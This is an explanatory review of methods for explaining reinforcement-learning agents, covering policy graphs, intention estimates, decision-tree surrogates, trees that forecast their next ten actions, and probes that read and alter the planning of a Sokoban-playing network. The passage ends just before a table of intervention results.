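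*Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) describes how the same records can answer two other questions. To answer "What will you do in this state?", the program reports the robot's most frequent action in that state. To answer "Why didn't you move north?", it looks for similar states in which the robot usually does move north and reports the predicates that differ, such as not having the part. This is a contrastive explanation, but like the other answers it covers only one action.

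### Following the edges

A *policy graph* extends the explanation to several steps. Each node is the set of states in which the same predicates are true. Each edge is labeled with an action and how often that action led from one node to the next. If the robot visited a node 100 times, moved north on 90 of those visits and reached the delivery area on 30 of those 90, the edge for that move gets a probability of 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities along a path estimates how likely the robot is to follow it, accounting for both its choices and the environment's responses.

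In a small environment, every state can have its own node. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) draws such graphs for agents that are given a goal, with one arrow from each state to the next. For one goal the agent reached reliably, the arrows from nearly every state led towards it, and all the neighbouring states led straight into it. For a goal it never reached, the graph broke into fragments. In the toy grid with a crate in the last column, the cell below the crate would have an arrow back to itself, so a reader could spot the trap before the robot drove into it.

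A map like this becomes unreadable with the 25,600 entries of the ten-door grid. Predicates shrink the graph by merging states, so the quality of the explanation depends on which states they merge.

### What, how and why

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues wanted graphs to explain actions by their purpose. They tested their method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

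A person first proposes some *desires*. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action that fulfils it in those states, such as "interact" when the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) uses the same approach for cars. For example, the desire to let a pedestrian cross covers states with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the car fulfils it by braking or stopping.

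The agent's *intention* for a desire d in state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil d. The program adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p}P(p)\,P(a_d\mid \text{last state of }p)$$

Each p is a path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, P(p) is the product of the probabilities along its edges, and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire. Suppose an agent carrying soup reaches the counter 80% of the time and otherwise loses the soup for good. At the counter, it delivers the soup 90% of the time and otherwise returns to where it started. The direct route contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Routes with one detour add about 0.06 and longer ones add very little, so the intention is about 0.78.

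To answer "What do you intend to do?", the program lists every desire whose intention is above a *commitment threshold* that the user sets. In one recorded state, an agent holding a dish in front of a finished pot intended to deliver soup, with a probability of 0.82. When asked how, the program returned these steps:

| Action | What changes | Intention afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | The agent holds soup instead of a dish, and the pot is empty | 0.82 |
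| Move right | The way to the serving counter is now down | 0.89 |
| Move down | The agent faces the counter, and the pot has onions in it again | 1.0 |
| Interact | The agent delivers the soup | Fulfilled |

The program put these steps together from the records, so the agent need not have represented any of them, even though they look like a plan. At each node the program picks the recorded next node with the highest intention, even if reaching it takes a lucky response from the environment, so the steps show how a delivery can succeed rather than how it usually goes. A second version draws the next node at random according to the frequencies, so it also produces examples of failure.

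To answer "Why are you taking this action?", the program compares the intention before the action with its expected value afterwards. For the first step above, it answered that interacting had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The increase is small because the intention is already an average over everything the agent might do next. If an agent always takes the same action in a node, the expected increase before the final step is zero, even when the action is essential. The program can then cite the chance that the action will help, but the same reasoning could justify an action that is unlikely to help, such as buying a lottery ticket.

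### How much behaviour the graph covers

The researchers score a graph on two measures. *Interpretability* is the share of time the agent spends in states with an intention above the threshold, and *reliability* is the average probability that the agent will fulfil such an intention. A higher threshold improves reliability but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. At a threshold of 0.5, one agent's graph attributed an intention 77% of the time, with 91% reliability. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time.

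Neither score means much by itself. An agent that acted at random also had high reliability, because in a few states random moves would soon fulfil a desire, but the agent was in those states less than 0.1% of the time. Both scores also depend on the graph. The 91% was calculated from the recorded frequencies, not by counting how often the agent went on to do what the graph predicted.

Gaps in the explanation can help developers. In one game, an agent had no apparent intention between steps 200 and 280. The researchers found that both pots were full of soup and that its partner was not passing it a dish. Later, the agent stood by the serving counter holding soup but kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter in front of it. The graph had no node for this situation because it had never come up in the recorded games.

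### Memory and intermediate goals

Policy graphs built from observations can miss what an agent remembers. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so it may act differently in two situations that look the same. Koul and colleagues (2019) turned such networks into *finite-state machines* in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Saulières describes the result as a Moore machine, in which each memory state has one action and each new observation determines the next memory state. A grid robot that sidesteps the crate might need one memory state for normal driving and another for having just failed to move up.

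In some environments, a small number of memory states and observations can represent the policy. But the states have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one stands for. *Re-understanding Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh et al., 2021) warned that reducing the finite-state machine to its smallest form can make this harder by merging states with different meanings.

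*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) groups states connected by likely paths under the policy. The method gives each transition a length of −log f, where f is its probability under the policy. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. In each group, the method then looks for *strategic states*, which lie on many of the likely paths out of the group.

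In an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. In a task with a locked door, the strategic states included looking for the key and picking it up, which make later steps possible. For large environments, the program considers only states within a few moves of the current one, so it finds nearby goals but not distant ones.

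Luss and colleagues compared strategic states with explanations from VIPER, which imitates a policy with a decision tree and so groups states by action. They used a small version of Pac-Man and two policies, one that ate food and one that hunted the ghost. People with technical backgrounds saw ten explanations of each type and said which policy each one described, or that it was unclear. After the researchers removed five apparent duplicates from 37 responses, participants were significantly more accurate with strategic states. They marked fewer than 5% of these explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. However, the researchers had designed the display for both methods, and choosing between two known policies is much easier than predicting an agent's next several steps.

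### Explanations written by a language model

Rules extracted from a large policy can be too long to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a decision tree to imitate the policy, takes the sequence of tests that leads to the current action, and has a language model explain it. The language model in *SySLLM* summarised only records of behaviour, while this one also receives the tree's tests, which indicate which facts mattered.

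In the main task, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of them hidden under rubble. An engineer who moves east might be exploring every room before clearing any rubble, or might be heading for rubble already found. GPT-4 tended to give the second explanation. In 20 ambiguous cases where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy 18 times when given the tree's tests and never when given only samples of the agent's behaviour. The tests showed that the agent was checking for unexplored rooms and ignoring rubble.

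The tests explain the current action, so they can be little help in predicting later ones. When agents that put rescue first were about to complete their current goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time from an explanation based on the tree, but 75% from one based on samples of behaviour.

Twenty-nine people, mostly university students, then predicted agents' next actions. Their odds of being right were 4 to 18 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with explanations based on samples, a plain listing of the tree's tests, or no explanation. They did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with a human expert's. Yet they showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those based on samples. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a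 different agent.

Participants also marked any statements they thought were false. Explanations they marked were not significantly more likely to contain invented content than those they left unmarked (p = 0.609). Zhang and colleagues do not report how often people accepted invented content. They conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions, but the data are too imprecise to rule out either fairly good detection or none at all. The result is still a good reason to prevent inventions instead of relying on readers to catch them.

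### Teams of agents

When several agents each follow their own policy, a separate graph for each agent doesn't show how they work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a team's run in a single diagram. Its nodes are completed tasks, labelled with the agents that did them, and its arrows show the order of the tasks. If the records don't establish the order of two tasks, no path connects them.

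The program also answers questions in the style of Hayes and Shah but adds "may" where the order is uncertain. For example, it might report that task A must be finished before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be finished first. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, every condition it found was uncertain, so a "when" answer would attach "may" to all of them.

In a study of the summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new diagrams and 3.1 with separate policy graphs. They rated the new diagrams significantly higher only for completeness. In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour better with the new answers for all three types of question ("when", "why not" and "what") and rated those answers higher on all seven measures.

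Boggess and colleagues also report that their diagrams are far smaller than the policy graphs, with eight nodes compared with 534 for a search-and-rescue team of nine agents. But each diagram covers only one run, while the policy graphs cover 100. The 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no single diagram could represent the team's policy.

### When the surrogate and the policy disagree

Whether an explanation read from a surrogate is also true of the agent depends on how closely the two match. An explanation that sounds reasonable is not evidence that they do. Climent and colleagues checked the match by letting the graph control the agent in a task that required balancing a pole on a cart for 200 steps. At each step, the graph-driven agent took the most frequent action in its current node.

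With Hayes and Shah's ten predicates, the pole often fell or the cart ran off the track. The predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving under it. Climent and colleagues added two predicates for this and tested 105 networks, some with little training.

| What chose each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The original network | 78.65% |
| The policy graph | 78.16% |
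| The network or the graph, picked at random | 72.95% |
| The network or a random action, picked at random | 5.54% |

The first two rows are almost identical, and the third suggests that the graph's actions rarely disrupt the network's strategy. But when the network and the graph started from the same positions, the correlation between how far each moved the cart was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who ask why an agent did something are usually asking about a particular run. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph may not explain a particular run precisely, although it gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy.

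Scores can also reveal a bad surrogate that other measures miss. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent and its partner scored 108 on average. With the simplest set of predicates, replacing the agent with its graph changed the score by 108, which suggests that the graph-driven agent achieved nothing. When the predicates included the partner's direction, the scores with the agent and with its graph were nearly equal. The graphs' interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the sets of predicates, so those measures alone would not have identified the failing graph.

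A more direct measure is how often the surrogate picks the same action as the policy. Zhang and colleagues' trees matched the policy 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and agent. Their system gives an explanation only when the two agree, so it never explains an action the agent didn't take. At 75% agreement, a quarter of the agent's decisions go unexplained, and these may be the unusual ones people most want explained. The tree and the policy can also choose the same action for different reasons, and Zhang and colleagues accept that no method of this kind guarantees a faithful explanation.

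Merging states can also mislead a reader who follows several steps through a graph. Suppose a robot carries parts east along a corridor and returns west without them, and the graph describes all these states only as "in the corridor". It will show the robot moving east half the time and west half the time. These frequencies are correct, but a reader who follows the edges will expect the robot to turn round repeatedly within the corridor, which it never does. Adding the predicate "carrying parts" fixes this, but each new predicate can double the number of nodes and leave fewer observations for each.

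High average agreement can also hide errors in rare states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent is rewarded only for going up on green and penalized for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks at random between left, down and right. A graph that merges green and yellow into one node will predict "left" for both. That prediction will be right about 91% of the time in that node but wrong at every green light, the only time the agent can earn a reward.

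A common way to compare graphs is to measure how uncertain the agent's action is in each node and average over time. By this measure, the graph that merges green with yellow scores better than one that merges red with yellow, because green lights are too rare to affect the average much. The second graph keeps green separate and can reproduce a perfect policy, but the agent's harmless random choices on red worsen its score.

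Giving every node equal weight would make rare states count for more, including ones that don't matter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues prefer to have a person write down what the agent should do in critical situations, such as going up on green. The graph that merges green with yellow cannot express this desire properly, which reveals the defect. This works only if someone already knows which situations are critical.

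## A decision tree that shows its next ten actions

A surrogate can disagree with the policy it imitates. One way to avoid this is to control the robot with the same decision tree that people read. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) argue in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* that this is not enough, because a decision tree usually gives only the current action, while people think in sequences. Someone who can follow every branch may still not know what the agent is about to do. Hirota and colleagues introduced the term *temporal interpretability* for the property these trees lack, and trained trees that output their next ten actions at every step.

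### How a tree learns from reward

An ordinary decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one quantity with a threshold, until it reaches a *leaf* that gives the action. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by making many small adjustments to its numbers, each in the direction that seems to raise the reward. This doesn't work with yes-or-no tests, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes none of the results.

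A *differentiable decision tree* replaces each question with a soft one:

$$y=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,(w\cdot x-b)\right)}$$

Here x lists the features that describe the state, w gives each feature a weight, b is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold. The result y, between 0 and 1, is the share of "yes" in the answer. The tree follows both branches at every question and mixes the leaves in proportion, so a small change in w or b changes the output only slightly. But this tree is about as hard to read as a small neural network, because every question involves every feature and every leaf contributes to the action.

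*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) trains soft trees by reward and then converts them into ordinary ones. The conversion keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each question and makes the answer a plain yes or no. Suppose a question has two features with weights 2 and 1, and a threshold of 1. Conversion drops the second feature and leaves "Is the first feature above 0.5?" If the features are 2 and 3, both versions answer yes. If they are 0.4 and 3, the soft version is 94% "yes", but the converted version answers no.

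These disagreements can ruin a policy. Conversion lowered the average score only from 500 to 499.5 in the pole-balancing task, but from 97.9 to −88 in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by converting the tree throughout training. The tree always acts on its yes-or-no answers, but the training program calculates adjustments as if the answers were soft. The finished tree therefore needs no conversion. In Lunar Lander, one such tree scored 300.5, while a comparable soft tree scored 289.0 before conversion and −126.6 after.

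The leaves of these trees contain formulas, because an engine's thrust can take any value. One leaf applies when the lander's left leg is off the ground, its horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and its angular velocity is above zero. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. A program can quickly check a whole tree of this kind, for example by calculating the hardest a car could accelerate when a pedestrian is within five metres.

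### Averaging the last ten chunks

Hirota and colleagues use the same kind of tree, but each leaf outputs an action chunk of ten steps. If the agent carried out a whole chunk before consulting the tree again, a person would see a new plan only every ten steps. The agent therefore consults the tree at every step, so the method needs a way to handle ten overlapping chunks.

In *temporal ensemble*, the agent averages what the last ten chunks proposed for the present moment:

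$$a_t=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{9}\eta^{\,k+1}\,a_t^{(t-k)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{9}\eta^{\,k+1}}$$

The term with superscript (t − k) is the action for the current step from the chunk predicted k steps ago. The coefficient η gives older predictions less weight. Hirota and colleagues set it to 0.75, so the newest chunk has about 26% of the weight and the oldest has 2%.

Averaging the chunks makes the car's movement smooth but delays its response. Suppose the car has been driving straight, and the steering angle in all its earlier chunks is zero. Something appears in the road, and the angle in the newest chunk is ten degrees left. The car steers only 2.6 degrees. If the angle is also ten degrees in the next two chunks, the car steers 4.6 degrees and then 6.1.

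To train the tree, Hirota and colleagues adapted a standard method called policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from what was expected is the *advantage*, written Â. Their version shares the credit or blame among the ten chunks, using the same weights w as the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{9}w_k\,\log\pi\!\left(a_t^{(t-k)}\mid s_{t-k}\right)\hat{A}_t\right]$$

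The weighted sum is not the exact log-probability of the action the agent took, so this formula is biased when η is below 1. Setting η to 1 weights every chunk equally and removes this bias, but performance got worse. In a windy version of Lunar Lander, the average score fell from 231.2 at η = 0.5 to 143.6 at η = 1. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the averaging limits the agent more than the bias does.

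The later actions in a chunk are partial commitments. Existing chunks determine 74% of the weight behind the next action, 19% for the action five steps ahead and 2% for the action nine steps ahead. A lower coefficient lets the agent respond faster but makes the displayed actions less binding, and Hirota and colleagues warn that the later ones might become noise.

### Forecasting without commitment

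In *temporal prediction*, the agent carries out only the first action of each chunk. The other nine are forecasts for the user, and training rewards them for being accurate:

$$L=\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{9}\log\pi_{i+1}(a_t\mid s_{t-i})$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient for the action the agent carries out. The second term makes the action the agent has just taken more likely in each of the chunks from one to nine steps earlier. It contains no advantage, so it trains the forecasts to match the agent's actions whether they turn out well or badly. The number λ sets how much accurate forecasts count compared with reward.

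The agent can depart from these forecasts at any time. This lets it respond immediately to a gust of wind, but the forecast it displayed a moment earlier will then be wrong. Forecasts can also mislead when very different futures are possible. The method treats each action as a draw from a bell curve, so training pushes a forecast towards the average of the possible actions. If the lander is equally likely to need a push left or right, the forecast will tend to show no push.

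Hirota and colleagues call the displayed chunks short-term plans, but neither method clearly meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. With temporal prediction, the nine forecasts do not affect the agent's actions. With temporal ensemble, they do, but nothing shows that the tree evaluates a sequence by predicting its consequences. Both agents are still reactive, although they display more than an ordinary reactive agent does.

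### Scores and size

Hirota and colleagues tested the trees on four simulated tasks: keeping a car in a curving lane, balancing a pole, landing the spacecraft, and landing it with strong wind, turbulence and random engine errors. They trained each type of policy three times from different random starting points. The table shows average scores and the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in each policy for the hardest task.

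| Policy | Lane keeping | Pole | Lander | Windy lander | Parameters, windy lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one action | 185 | 1,000 | 294 | 272 | 450 |
| Small network, ensemble | 190 | 1,000 | 296 | 270 | 756 |
| Small network, prediction | 193 | 1,000 | 295 | 273 | 756 |
| Tree, one action | 194 | 1,000 | 288 | 248 | 75 |
| Tree, ensemble | 179 | 1,000 | 259 | 161 | 440 |
| Tree, prediction | 162 | 1,000 | 297 | 229 | 506 |
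| Warm-started tree, one action | 195 | 1,000 | 298 | 259 | 171 |
| Warm-started tree, ensemble | 195 | 1,000 | 285 | 258 | 506 |
| Warm-started tree, prediction | 196 | 1,000 | 294 | 246 | 573 |

Every policy in the table reached the score that counts as solving its task. Outputting ten actions made little difference to the networks but made decision trees harder to train from scratch, especially when they used temporal ensemble in windy conditions.

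*Warm-starting* largely solved this problem. Hirota and colleagues trained a larger neural network to output chunks, fitted a tree to its behaviour, and then continued training the tree by reward. The tree starts as a surrogate for the network, but the reward training turns it into a policy in its own right. On the windy lander, the fitted trees scored 129 with ensemble and 176 with prediction. Further training raised these scores to 258 and 246, close to the 259 of a warm-started tree that outputs one action.

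On the windy lander, outputting chunks increased the average size of trees trained from scratch from about 75 parameters to between 440 and 506. Almost all the growth is in the leaves. Each output needs nine numbers, one for each of the lander's eight features and a constant. Each step has two outputs, one for the main engine and one for the side engines, so a leaf needs 18 numbers for one step and 180 for ten.

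To limit this growth, the algorithm adds and removes leaves during training. When rewards are low and the tree has stopped learning to tell states apart, it splits a leaf that the agent uses often but that produces little variety. It removes leaves that the agent rarely reaches. In the three easier tasks, the warm-started trees with chunks had 51% to 79% fewer parameters than networks with the same chunks. On the windy lander, the trees had only 24% to 33% fewer, and a network that outputs one action was smaller than either tree.

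Parameter counts also give a poor idea of how readable these trees are. In the ordinary lander task, the counts imply that the final trees with chunks had only two leaves, so the readable part was a single yes-or-no question. The ten actions come from formulas in the leaves, and Hirota and colleagues omit these formulas from their drawings to avoid clutter. A person can easily see which leaf the lander has reached but would have to read the ten actions from a display. A neural network trained the same way can provide the same display, so the forecasts don't require a tree.

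### Forecasting a crash

To show how an engineer might use the forecasts, Hirota and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on the windy lander. They fed its chunks into a mathematical model of the lander and checked whether the simulated craft would crash. In four runs, the agent never predicted an ending of either kind. The table shows the other 96.

| | Predicted a safe landing | Predicted a crash |
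|---|---|---|
| Landed safely | 50 | 29 |
| Crashed | 2 | 15 |

The forecasts were right in 65 runs (68%). A program that always predicted a safe landing would have been right in 79 (82%), but it would have missed all 17 crashes, and the forecasts caught 15 of them. Hirota and colleagues regard the forecasts' caution as a strength, since a missed crash can be far worse than a false alarm.

Whether it is a strength depends on how much worse a crash is than a false alarm. Of the 44 alarms, 29 were false. Suppose that stepping in always prevents a crash but does some harm when it isn't needed. Acting on the alarms is then better than never stepping in if a crash is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If a crash is more than 25 times as bad, it is better to step in every time, because preventing the two missed crashes outweighs the harm of 50 more unnecessary interventions. The alarms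 are most useful between these limits. The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, since 50 of the 52 runs with a predicted safe landing did end safely.

With only 17 crashes, the share the agent would catch in the long run could plausibly be as low as 64%. The paper also doesn't report how often the nine forecast actions match the agent's later actions, which would be the most direct test of temporal prediction. On the windy lander, where the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict, training gave accurate forecasts very little weight (λ was 0.005, compared with 1 in the other three tasks).

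The warnings came about seven steps before the crash. Each step in Lunar Lander's simulator lasts a fiftieth of a second, so they gave about 0.14 seconds of notice. A person could not react in that time, but an automatic safety system might, and an engineer could study the last seven steps afterwards. Predicting ten actions would give a person more useful notice if each action lasted a second.

An engineer with a model of the lander could also run the policy in that model, as van der Waa and colleagues did with their grid agent. Such a rollout would work for a tree that outputs one action at a time. Hirota and colleagues do not compare the two methods, so the crash test doesn't show that the forecasts add anything to an ordinary rollout.

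### Whether people can follow the trees

Hirota and colleagues did not test their trees on people. An illustration in the paper shows a person becoming more confident after seeing a car's intended path, an effect they hope for but did not measure. Earlier studies tested trees that output one action at a time.

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a tree, a list of rules and a neural network for balancing the pole, and asked them what each controller would do in five situations. People worked faster with the tree and the rules and rated them easier to understand. The network was a simplified version, and after seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

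Paleja, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with 34 people, who had to calculate a car's acceleration and lane changes on a simulated highway. They were faster and more accurate with a tree than with a network. Neither a picture of the traffic nor practice helped. The participants were doing arithmetic with values they had been given, so the study shows that people can trace a tree, but not that they can foresee where the car will go. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on the same kind of tree, acknowledges that ordinary users may not be able to interpret an output such as a steering angle. Showing them the next ten steering angles may therefore not help much.

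Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, came closer to testing foresight. They showed 231 people short videos of a simulated car on a highway and asked them to choose its next sequence of actions from five options. Participants answered four such questions, then answered them again with an explanation of the car's policy. Those given a decision tree got more answers right than those given either of two written descriptions. The tree gives one action at a time, so the mismatch Hirota and colleagues describe does not stop people from predicting several steps, at least in a familiar setting such as driving. But participants rated the easier of the two descriptions as more useful than the tree.

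Understanding an agent better doesn't necessarily help people work with it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), 48 people watched a human and an AI helper play the building game Minecraft. Every two minutes, the researchers paused the game and asked questions, including what the helper would do next. People predicted the helper's behaviour better when they could see its decision tree than when they had no explanation. The tree had four leaves and highlighted the current path.

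Another 30 people then built a house with the helper. The 13 less skilled players finished faster when a short phrase described what the helper was doing, but seeing its tree did not speed them up. The 17 more skilled players were slower with explanations than without. Players still rated the helper as more intelligent when they could see its tree. The researchers suggest that skilled players lost more by paying attention to the explanation than they gained from it.

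*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found no direct gain in performance from showing people their partner's decision tree. Fifty people played Overcooked, the kitchen game from the previous section, with one of five kinds of partner. Two groups played with the same decision-tree partner, but only one could see the tree between rounds, and their scores did not differ significantly. Letting people edit the tree helped in one of the two kitchens. Each group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

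The Overcooked trees had only two or three leaves, with actions such as "get an onion", which a separate planner turned into individual moves. Each such action covers several steps and has a name people understand, so it may be closer to how people think about the future than ten engine settings are.

### What a test would have to show

A convincing experiment would give everyone the same agent and vary only what they see. One group would see the current action and another the next ten actions. A third group would need to see a simulated rollout, because an ordinary policy can provide one without special training. A fourth group could see forecasts from a different agent, since useless explanations can satisfy people as much as useful ones. Repeating the comparison with a neural network that makes the same forecasts would show whether the tree itself adds anything.

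*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used a design that could be adapted for this purpose. Its 340 participants were licensed US drivers. One kind of explanation described only what the car perceived, a second added what this meant, and a third also described what would happen next. A control condition had no explanation. Comparing the second and third kinds isolates the effect of information about the future.

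Participants should then have to use that information, such as by predicting where the lander will be in ten steps or deciding when to take over. The task would have to run slowly enough for them to respond. Team scores alone would not be enough. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, people played Overcooked with a tree that predicts its human partner's behaviour and uses the prediction to choose its own action. This version earned the highest average reward in all five kitchens, but that doesn't show whether anyone understood the tree.

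For the lander, the most informative measures would be how many crashes people prevented and how often they took over unnecessarily. The researchers should report the runs with wrong forecasts separately. If people who saw the next ten actions prevented more crashes overall but followed false alarms as readily as true ones, they would have learned to obey the forecast without learning when to trust it.

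## Plans found inside a Sokoban-playing network

Hirota and colleagues' trees output ten actions because they were trained to do so. A network trained only to win can also carry information about its later actions, but this information is in its internal activations, which people watching it play can't see. Researchers have found such a *latent plan* in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target.

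The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless the corner is a target. Other pushes also make a level unsolvable but look like progress. Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box starts beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, while another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The player has to push it out of the way instead, and can see the reason to do so only by thinking ahead to the far end.

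### A network with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Later researchers studied a version with three recurrent layers, which keep numbers in memory from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs all three layers in order, three times. Each pass is called a *tick*.

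Each layer stores its numbers in 32 grids, called *channels*, that have the same shape as the board, so each square has 32 numbers in every layer. To update a square, a layer applies a *kernel*, a small block of weights, to the numbers in the three-by-three area around it. The layer uses the same kernel for every square. A final stage turns the last layer's numbers into a move.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC as a model-free agent on 900,000 levels. They wanted to know whether it would learn to plan anyway, and they judged this by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra computation time.

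The DRC did all three. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. The DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it wait at the start of each level, which gave it more ticks on the same board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and measured a 4.7% gain from six waiting steps.

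These results did not prove that the network plans. Extra ticks would help any process that needs several passes to reach a stable result, including one that never represents a sequence of moves. For example, a network could gradually mark squares as dangerous, starting from the walls and corridors, and then avoid pushing boxes onto them. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to copy a planner's moves almost perfectly should count as planning, and their tests could not distinguish such a network from a planner.

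### Reading future moves from the network

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them and be influenced by them, so they looked inside the network for each of these. They began with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activations. They chose two questions about each square of the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square later in the level, and if so, from which direction will it come next time?
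- Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction will the next push go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish 3,000 levels and then labelled every earlier position. They tested the probes on another 1,000 levels.

A large probe might work out the agent's route by itself from the positions of the walls and boxes, in which case its accuracy would show what the probe can compute rather than what the network represents. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues kept the probes very small. Each one received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 160 adjustable numbers, or 32 for each answer. They also trained baseline probes that received the raw picture of the board instead of the network's activations.

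The probes on the activations did far better than the baseline for both questions and in all three layers. Including the surrounding squares in their input hardly helped them, although it helped the baseline a good deal. The information about what will happen on a square is therefore mostly stored in the activations at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The drawings often contained mistakes, but these were mostly in the agent's own steps between pushes, and the box routes were more accurate.

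### How the plan takes shape

The researchers could redraw the arrows after every tick and watch a plan develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another one. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced those arrows. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

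The network also formed plans on boards unlike any in its training. When the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall, the arrows changed to lead around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to it in some levels but not others. On boards with no player, where no move was possible, the arrows still connected boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what the network can do, and most come from levels designed to make plans easy to see. They also measured the effect over 1,000 levels in which the agent had to wait five steps before moving. The arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

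The corridor levels provide a stronger test. If the network detects the danger by extending a route back from the far end, it should need more time to process a longer corridor, and it did. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two waiting steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen.

The DRC sometimes gains thinking time by pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a small circle near the start of a level without touching any boxes, even though every step reduces its reward. When the pacing began, the arrows were less accurate than at comparable moments in other levels, and they improved faster while it lasted. Making the agent wait six steps first eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with a wait of the same length, the agent's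 next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels. In one level described in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an agent that paced at first took a more direct route when given time to think beforehand.

An onlooker would probably mistake the agent's pacing for confusion. A policy graph would show that the agent circles near the start, but not why. To understand the purpose, an observer has to see the plan changing while the agent circles.

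### Changing the plan

To show that the DRC acts on its plans and doesn't merely carry them, Bush and colleagues made an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, which describes the pattern of activations that the probe takes as a sign of that answer. The researchers added this pattern to the activations at a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

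Here g is the 32 numbers stored for the square at (x, y), and w is the probe's weights for answer k. For example, if k is "never", the change should make the network treat the square as one it will not use.

They tried this in 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns from untrained, random probes. The table shows the success rates.

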